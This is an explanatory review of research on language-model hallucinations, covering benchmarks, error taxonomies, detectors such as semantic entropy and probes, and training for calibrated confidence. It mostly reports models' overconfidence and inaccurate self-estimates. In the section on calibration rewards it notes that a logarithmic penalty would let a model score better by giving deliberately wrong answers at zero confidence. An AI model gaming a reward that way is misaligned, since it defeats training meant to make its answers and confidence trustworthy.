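Post-training can turn a guess into a confident error. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) note in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that standard post-training tends to concentrate probability on the most likely answer. As an invented example, suppose a pretrained model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is wrong. If post-training had the effect of raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1, they would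 become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The model would then give the wrong answer in most samples without having learned anything new about the question.

Some of this damage seems to be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3 models already trained with reinforcement learning and finetuned them on correct answers, using the models' own outputs for the mathematics and trivia tasks. Their average calibration error was then 0.034, compared with 0.135 for models given reinforcement learning instead. Restoring calibration can make a model unsure again about a wrong guess it had become overconfident in, so that it can abstain. It would help less with a falsehood that the training text repeats, because the pretrained model is likely to be confident of it too.

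### How often models answer wrongly

The most current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), and three scores follow:

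index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a model that declines every question scores zero. At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. The hallucination rate is the share of missed questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, not the share of all answers that are wrong.

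The newest results are on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model of November 2026, ranks first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the new name for the index, and the page describes it in the same terms. About 12% of the model's answers were therefore wrong, and the other 9% were partial or missing. So the model gave a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

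Artificial Analysis (2026) also compared two earlier Claude models in September, on the original questions. Claude Fable 5.1 got slightly more questions right than Claude Fable 5, but when it didn't get a question right, it more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The two effects cancelled out in the index. The table shows these results next to three from the launch, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

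| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

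Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers but doesn't measure the model's confidence in them. It records no probabilities and asks each question once, so the scores don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 would repeat its wrong answers or give different ones each time. Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that the index hardly moved, but individual answers can change even when the index doesn't. The 12% is best read as an upper limit on the model's rate of confident errors on these questions. The questions are deliberately hard, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

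Counting confident errors directly requires a confidence score for every answer. Huang and colleagues made such a count for Mistral-7B, but no comparable count exists for the newest models on AA-Omniscience.

### More knowledge, or better judgement of its limits

Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing known facts from unknown ones. They suspect that making this distinction is inherently hard. In the studies they reviewed, confidence scores separated right from wrong factual answers with an AUROC of roughly 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and this share falls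 below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

The AA-Omniscience results for Anthropic's models fit the claim well. The share of wrong answers fell from 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 12% for Claude Fable 5.2, but the hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 57%. Wrong answers became rarer because the newer model answered far more questions correctly, even though it declined a smaller share of the rest.

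Google's own newest models look different. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the questions. But its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best on the page, so its accuracy can't be much above 66%, compared with 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Either it has learned fewer of the answers, or it withholds right answers along with wrong ones, as the simulation would predict, and the scores alone can't establish which. A rate that low shows that frequent wrong answers are partly a developer's choice. Even LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8%.

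Yona and colleagues prefer models to express uncertainty rather than decline to answer. They want a model's wording to match its internal confidence, so that "I'm fairly sure" means it would probably give the same answer again. By design, this does not address errors that the model would repeat every time, which they call "honest mistakes" and say only more knowledge can fix. That follows if the model lacks the right answer, but some confident errors disappear when the user rewords the question, which means the model already had the knowledge.

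## Sorting errors by whether the model can reach the right answer

Suppose a model names the wrong band when asked which famous group played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It may never have learned that the answer is Oasis, or it may have learned this and failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and point out that the two failures look identical in an accuracy score but need different fixes. If the fact is missing, someone has to supply it through more training or a document in the prompt. If the fact is there, a different prompt, reasoning before answering, or further post-training may be enough.

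Researchers often choose a fix without checking which kind of error they have. Of the 91 hallucination papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 15% concluded that the model needed outside knowledge. Most of these (11% of the 91) had not tested whether changing the prompt removed the error.

### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues take a question the model has answered wrongly, reword it without adding hints, and ask it again under several instructions and randomness settings. If any attempt gives the right answer, the error is recoverable. If no attempt is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, they count the question separately as expressed uncertainty. If every attempt is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the error is persistent.

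Kim and colleagues tried 30 rephrasings per question and found that about ten gave nearly the same labels as all 30 (a Cohen's kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of about 0.8). They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They labelled the errors once using three instructions that asked only for an answer, and once with a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. They also ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the original questions. The detection and correction figures below are averages over the seven that rely on uncertainty.

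| | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, answer-only prompts | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" labels | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected once detected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
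| Corrected once detected, "I don't know" labels | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

Part of the fall in persistent errors from 36% to 4% comes from the labelling rule. A single "I don't know" among the attempts is enough for a question not to count as a persistent error, even if the model gives a confident wrong answer to the user's wording. The fall therefore shows that the model can be brought to express doubt about most of these questions, but not that it will do so when a user asks them.

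Adding rephrasings can lower the persistent count but never raise it, because a single right answer reclassifies a question and later wrong answers don't change it back. If each rephrasing had an independent 3% chance of drawing out the right answer, ten would produce at least one right answer 26% of the time, and thirty would do so 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the persistent share as an upper limit on the knowledge a model cannot reach.

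The same rule also counts lucky guesses. A model picking at random among 20 plausible years has a 40% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that their rephrasings did not, on average, make the right answer more likely than the original question did. That is good evidence that the rephrasings did not hint at the answer, but it does not rule out luck.

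Recoverable errors are also hard to correct. For a typical one, Gemma answered only 17% of the rephrasings correctly, and Llama 13%. A majority vote would usually return a wrong answer, and a user without an answer key couldn't tell which of the several answers to trust.

### Which errors existing methods can fix

On average, detectors that rely on uncertainty missed half of the persistent errors that the model still made when told it could say "I don't know". This makes sense, since the model never expressed doubt on these questions. The miss rate varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

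The gap in correction is much clearer. The seven methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected and under 4% of the persistent ones. Among all 14 methods, those that adjust the model while it writes or check its answer afterwards corrected almost no persistent errors, while those that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20%. Even the outside-knowledge methods did better on recoverable errors, perhaps because the material they added often didn't contain the fact the model needed.

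Persistent errors do not resist correction by definition, even though Kim and colleagues selected them for resisting rewording. The correction methods were given only the original question, and the gap also appeared for methods that do no rewording. Still, the result is not very surprising. The model probably assigns a very low probability to a right answer that never appears in dozens of attempts, so a small adjustment to the model will seldom make that answer the most likely one.

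### Starting from facts the model gets right

Simhi and colleagues work in the opposite direction in *HACK*, first finding facts that a model gets right and then looking for prompts that make it fail. They put each question to the model six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. They generate one answer by taking the most likely token at every step and sample the other five at a temperature of 0.5. They count a fact as known if all six answers exactly match the reference answer, and as unknown if none does.

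Llama-3.1-8B got all six answers right on 66% of TriviaQA questions and none right on 31%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the figures were 31% and 64%. Simhi and colleagues set aside the few questions where the model got only some answers right.

They then asked about the known facts again under four kinds of prompt: instructions to be truthful, text written in the voice of a persona, realistic requests for help, and a story, with spelling mistakes, about a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters now answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known facts incorrectly, depending on the model, questions and prompt.

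Telling a model to be truthful did not prevent these errors. Llama-3.1-8B originally said that the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear, which is the reference answer. When the prompt included the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", it said the Arctic fox. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, so the instruction may not be the whole cause, but neither change should have affected the answer.

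Different models also failed on mostly different facts. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on facts that both knew, and found that only 9% to 16% of the errors made by either model were made by both.

### Steering as a check on stored knowledge

Six right answers are good evidence that a model has a fact. Six wrong ones are weaker evidence that it doesn't. Simhi and colleagues tested their labels by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it writes. They recorded the activity at the end of right answers and of wrong answers, averaged each set, and added the difference to the model's state on new questions:

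new state = old state + α × (F − H)

Here F is the average for right answers, H is the average for wrong ones, and α sets the strength of the push. The push was applied at 48 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. It contains no information about the question, so it should help only if the model already has the answer.

Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on facts the models seemed to lack. The gap appeared in all three models and under all four kinds of prompt, which is evidence that the labels are right for the groups as a whole, but steering can't show whether the label is right for an individual error. Around four in five errors on known facts remained after steering, so a model may still have the right answer stored even when steering fails to correct an error. And if the small gains in the other group were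 not due to chance, the six-answer test missed some facts the models knew.

### Adding certainty

Crossing knowledge with certainty gives four kinds of error, for which Simhi and colleagues have these names:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the cut-off t that minimized

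(wrong answers above t) + (right answers below t)

By this standard, the models made 9% to 43% of their errors on known facts with high certainty. Such errors are much rarer as a share of all known facts. Under the realistic prompts, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 9.2% of the Natural Questions facts it knew, and about 40% of those errors had a high token probability. High-certainty errors therefore affected a little under 4% of the facts it knew in Natural Questions, and about 1% in TriviaQA.

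Unless a cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, some wrong answers will fall above it, so these errors could be noise. Simhi and colleagues reply that the same errors tend to recur. On Natural Questions, the high-probability errors under two different prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, makes a tougher comparison, between the most and least certain errors. The most certain overlapped by 18% to 36% and the least certain by 10% to 29%. High-certainty errors recur more, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with random sets suggests.

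In one example from the earlier paper, Mistral's post-trained version correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, but named J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99, when the request came in a childlike voice. A famous name that fits the topic had replaced the right one, much as people accept Moses in place of Noah in a question about the ark. Other examples show how hard these errors are to mark. The paper counts "species richness" as a wrong name for the number of different species in an area because the reference answer was "biodiversity", but ecologists would accept "species richness" and might prefer it. In *HACK*, a manual check of 40 supposed errors found one that was essentially correct.

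### Where the two schemes disagree

Kim and colleagues count a fact as reachable if the model gives the right answer at least once in many attempts. Simhi and colleagues require six right answers out of six. The examples below show how five invented errors would be sorted. The model doesn't say it is unsure in any of them.

| Model's behaviour | Kim and colleagues | Simhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
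| Right six times out of six, then wrong with high probability under a new instruction | Recoverable | Knows the fact, high certainty |
| Wrong six times out of six, but right in two of ten rephrasings | Recoverable | Lacks the fact |
| Gives the same wrong date every time, having learned it from a reference work | Persistent | Lacks the fact, high certainty |
| Gives the same wrong date every time, having made it up | Persistent | Lacks the fact, high certainty |
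| Gives a different wrong date every time | Persistent | Lacks the fact, low certainty |

The second row is likely to be the most common disagreement, because for the typical recoverable error in Kim and colleagues' data, the model gave the right answer to only about one rephrasing in six or eight. "Recoverable" is therefore a much broader category than "knows the fact".

The last row shows that a persistent error can involve different wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which would count as one persistent error if no rephrasing of the question produced the right date or an admission of doubt. Checking whether samples agree would expose that error but not the two above it.

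It makes sense for an audit to record both how many rephrasings gave the right answer and how certain the model was of the wrong one. Both schemes require an answer key, so they can only sort errors that someone has already found.

### Out of reach is not the same as absent

Both tests can miss knowledge that a model has. To measure how much they miss, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, sampled 128 answers to each question from each of three small models. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning to answer factual questions, rewarding only right answers and keeping every tested fact out of the training set. Among the questions a model had first got wrong, the training fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 right answers in the earlier samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and 6% to 13% of those with none.

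The training could not have taught the models these facts, so some of the answers that never appeared in 128 samples were probably already in the weights. Better guessing may explain part of that last figure. The pattern suggests that reachability is a matter of degree, and that the line between "persistent" and "recoverable" errors depends on how hard the tester tries.

Reasoning before answering can also help a model recall facts that it misses under repeated sampling without reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, and drew up to 100 answers per question in each mode. With reasoning on, the models found the right answer to more questions, in some cases nearly twice as many. Most of the questions were simple and needed no chain of deductions.

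Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Recalling related facts helped further, but if some of those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too. Kim and colleagues' instructions asked for a bare answer, so the model might have avoided some of the errors they labelled persistent if it had reasoned first.

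Calderon and colleagues tried to measure storage more directly, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model supplies it more than half the time when given the passage leading up to it. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two of these ask for the fact in the order Wikipedia gives it and two in reverse, as with "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

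GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning led to correct answers on 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall without it, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored.

Changing only the wording made no significant difference on average. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because rewording can correct some answers and make as many others wrong. Reversing the question had a larger effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Rare facts were also harder to recall than popular ones, even when the model had stored both.

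The two sorting schemes may not fully carry over to stronger models. Kim and colleagues tested models of 8 and 12 billion parameters, and the largest in Simhi and colleagues' work had 27 billion. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 models had neither stored nor worked out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A leading model's errors are therefore probably more often failures of recall than a small model's are. This is less certain for facts from outside Wikipedia, because developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training text. Calderon and colleagues did not measure confidence, so it is unclear from their figures how many of the failures were confident errors.

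### Memorized or made up

None of these schemes distinguishes a falsehood the model learned from one it makes up the same way each time. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their "uninformed guess" category covers both, and their earlier paper excludes errors the model treats as true. The Certainty of Response Index, which is used with students, doesn't make this distinction either.

The difference affects how to correct the error. If a model makes up a date because it has none, supplying the date or teaching the model to decline should be enough. If it learned a false date, it may also have learned other things that fit with that date, and a correction has to change those too.

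A tester can also check whether the model reasons from the claim. Suppose a model always says that a certain museum opened in 1887, when it opened in 1878. In fresh conversations that mention neither date, the tester could ask whether someone could have visited the museum in 1880, and in which year it turned 50. Answers of "no" and "1937" would suggest that the model holds the false date as a fact about the museum. If the answers fit no single date, the model more likely produces 1887 only in reply to the original question.

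Consistent answers could also come from guessing. A model might guess from a little-known painter's Italian surname that the painter was born in Italy and spoke Italian. To check for this, the tester could replace the name with an invented Italian one. If the answer stays the same, the model is probably following a general pattern and has learned nothing about that painter.

Asking the question in reverse is a poor test, because models often fail to recall even true facts that way. Multiple-choice questions are fairer, since Calderon and colleagues found that models recognized the answers to reverse questions about as well as to direct ones, or better. With an open model, a tester can also check the version from before post-training. If that version spreads its probability over many dates, post-training probably turned a guess into a stable answer. If it already strongly favours 1887, the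 date more likely came from the training text. A search can confirm this if the developer has published that text.

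## Judging an answer by the model's own confidence and consistency

A user who asks about a drug interaction usually has no correct answer to compare the response with, and the easiest place to look for signs of error is the model itself. Its token probabilities, its assessment of its own answer, its stated confidence and the variation among its repeated answers all help to identify guesses. These signals help much less when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and training has so far improved the detection of guesses more than the detection of these repeated errors.

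### Token probability and P(True)

Token probability takes no extra computation, since the model calculates it while writing. However, it depends on the wording as well as the fact. If a model puts nearly all its probability on a museum having opened in 1887, but splits it evenly between the wordings "1887" and "In 1887", each wording gets a probability of only about 0.5. Many closed models also don't show users these probabilities.

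P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, takes one short extra call to compute. It can catch slips that the model detects when it checks the answer. But the same weights produce both the answer and the probability, so a model that learned a false date in training will probably rate that date as true.

### Asking for a number

Any chatbot can state its confidence as a number. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how well such numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, using 99 trivia questions and two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Confidence stated along with the answer separated them very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude. Asking in a second call for the probability that the answer was true worked about as well (0.92 and 0.96). Agreement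 with three extra samples was less accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.77 and 0.79). All three samples repeated the wrong answer on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

Those AUROCs are imprecise, because a single wrong answer at top confidence can lower a score based on nine errors by up to 0.11. The wording of the request also mattered. When Meyer and colleagues rephrased it without changing its meaning, between 4% and 9% of the same answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8.

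Stated confidence did far worse on 237 questions from China's nurse licensing exam. *Performance of the Large Language Models* counts a score of 8 or more as high confidence, and the four models it tested gave such scores to between 88% and 94% of their wrong answers. GPT-4o rated only five answers below 8, and checking those by hand would have caught four of its 71 errors. Trusting every answer rated 8 or above therefore gives a user almost no protection, though smaller differences among the high scores might have helped catch more errors.

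People are often overconfident too, so psychologists have compared them with chatbots. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked 502 people and two chatbots to predict American football games in the 2023–24 season and to estimate how many they would get right. People estimated 58.7% and got 60.6%. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated 67.1% and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%. On this task, neither chatbot was clearly worse than people at predicting its own score.

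Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that when researchers asked again after a task, people usually lowered their estimates of their own performance, but the chatbots did not. In a drawing game, Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognize about 10 of 20 sketches. It recognized fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognized 14.4. Cash and colleagues think chatbots almost certainly lack the cues that people get from doing a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind.

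Those chatbots are now old. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 newer models by asking them, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. The main score is

withdrawal rate for wrong answers − withdrawal rate for right answers

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with a difference of 39 percentage points, though it ranked only ninth for accuracy. Five models, four of them Geminis, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, even though it scored 100% on four of the five tasks. Cacioli ran each test once, so small differences between models may be noise. But noise probably doesn't explain the results on six questions designed to mislead, where 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept every answer, and bet on all of them.

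### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, costs the most because the model has to answer the question many times. A common version works like this:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question, with some randomness.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. A language model trained to recognize entailment makes this judgement.
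3. Work out the share pₖ of the answers in each group k, and compute

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "It opened in 1887" entails "It opened in the 1880s", but not the reverse, so those answers go in different groups. "1887" and "In 1887" go in the same group, which avoids the problem of wording affecting token probability. Some versions weight each answer by its probability instead of counting every answer equally.

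Suppose the museum really opened in 1878, and three models each answer ten times:

| Ten sampled answers | Most common answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 five times, 1878 three times, 1890 twice | Wrong | 1.03 |
| 1878 eight times, 1887 twice | Right | 0.50 |
| 1887 ten times | Wrong | 0 |

The last row has one group with a share of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The method correctly treats the first model's answer as more suspect than the second's. But it gives the third model's false date the best possible score, better than the score of the model that is usually right.

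### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are and how well detectors catch them. They recorded a model's most likely answer, then drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers entailed one another, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. A larger model marked the answers, and a manual check of 300 of its marks found one mistake.

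Fifteen samples make a fairly strict test. An answer the model gives 80% of the time would pass only about 4% of the time, and one it gives 95.5% of the time would pass about half the time. The count still depends on the temperature, because more randomness would reduce agreement between samples.

Tan and colleagues applied the test to nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, five from the Qwen2.5 family and four Llamas. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a greater share of the larger models' errors. It is unclear whether the trend continues in today's much larger models.

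Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause. Partial or outdated memory may contribute, since *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (2026) found that it caused much stronger overconfidence than complete ignorance did.

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built one test set for each type of error. Both sets had the same number of errors and an equal number of right answers. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it finishes an answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs in the May 2025 preprint, across four models and two sets of questions. The version published that November at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, reports the same main findings.

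| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The probes in both rows were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Probes trained and tested on the same set did somewhat better.

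Semantic entropy drops from best to worst among the three methods that need no training. Much of that drop follows from the definition. If an error has zero entropy, a right answer can at best tie with it, so AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. Scores can still be slightly above 0.5 if the detector's own ten samples vary more than the fifteen used for labelling.

The other detectors don't measure agreement, so their lower scores are more informative. A self-consistent error evidently tends to have a high token probability too, and the model often rates it as true when shown it again. P(True) still has some value, with an AUROC of about 0.75 in the best cases, so a model can give the same wrong answer every time and still rate it a little lower than a correct one.

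The last row shows what a second model can add. Tan and colleagues noticed that self-consistent errors rarely coincide between models. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's internal activity, and combined the two scores:

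score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose the weight λ on separate validation questions. The second model only has to read the answer, which takes much less compute than sampling ten new answers. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to between 0.836 and 0.845, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, which means that all the evidence came from the stronger model and the method was no longer self-assessment.

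### Consistent models and repeated mistakes

Developers often have a model check its own work, and they might reasonably prefer one whose checks agree with what it wrote. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten leading models for this kind of consistency. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers it. The paper compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

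The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for medical exam scores. Consistency runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and in their statistical model a rise of 0.3 multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.4. The link is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66).

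The link also weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then assesses it. A model that approves nearly everything it reads might look consistent and also overlook missing safety warnings, and they acknowledge that they have not fully separated this habit from consistency. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes. It does suggest that a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is right.

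### Rewarding calibrated confidence

One way to improve self-assessment is to change what training rewards. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and use a different reward, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

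reward = c − (q − c)²

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) scores a model on both its answer and its stated confidence, q. A wrong answer loses 0.90 points at 95% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where the reward averages p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right.

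Some other penalties would encourage deliberate mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would score at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning, on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

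| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other questions, ordinary training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other questions, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration on HotpotQA became almost perfect with little loss of accuracy. On the other questions, the calibration error halved but was still large. The model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers on different attempts. An AUROC of 0.68 or 0.69 is modest, and slightly below the 0.71 at which abstaining made Yona and colleagues' simulated model lose about half of its right answers.

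The training questions may also have made it easier for the model to learn to doubt its answers. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. This is useful, but when the model recalls a false fact from memory, there is no missing paragraph for it to notice.

### Matching stated confidence to consistency

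In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google pursue the goal that Yona and colleagues favour, which is to make a model's expressed confidence match its internal confidence. They call this match faithful calibration and estimate internal confidence from agreement among the model's samples.

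During training, the model attaches a confidence figure to each sentence it writes. It then predicts what share of those figures will be close to the measured agreement. The accuracy of this prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

When an answer's confidence figures are more faithful than average, training multiplies the part of the learning signal that rewards faithfulness by 1 + Z. The model therefore learns most from faithful answers whose faithfulness it also judged correctly.

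Training on 2,000 trivia questions raised average faithfulness over ten tasks from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the Z term, the same training gave scores of only 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a prompt designed to improve its faithfulness.

These are large gains for a user who wants to know whether a model is guessing. But as with Yona and colleagues' proposal, self-consistent errors go undetected, because a perfectly faithful model would state them with certainty. Liu and colleagues also reward correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy, which should reduce this problem, but a high faithfulness score doesn't show that the model has become less confident in such errors.

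### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Perhaps a model could learn to spot its repeated errors if it were trained directly to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option, and trained the model to predict this number before answering.

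Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics kept out of the training set. Yax and colleagues then asked what the models had learned, by comparing the predictions with a measure of consistency. If H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over M options, then

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

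Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all the probability on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A model that had learned to predict accuracy should report almost no confidence in this case, while one that relied on consistency would report high confidence.

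On medical questions from new topics, the trained models based their confidence mostly on the consistency of their answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high confidence to many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing.

In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test used easy multiplications, which closely resemble the other sums in the training set. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, confidence again followed consistency. Over 38,581 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions became less similar to the training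 data.

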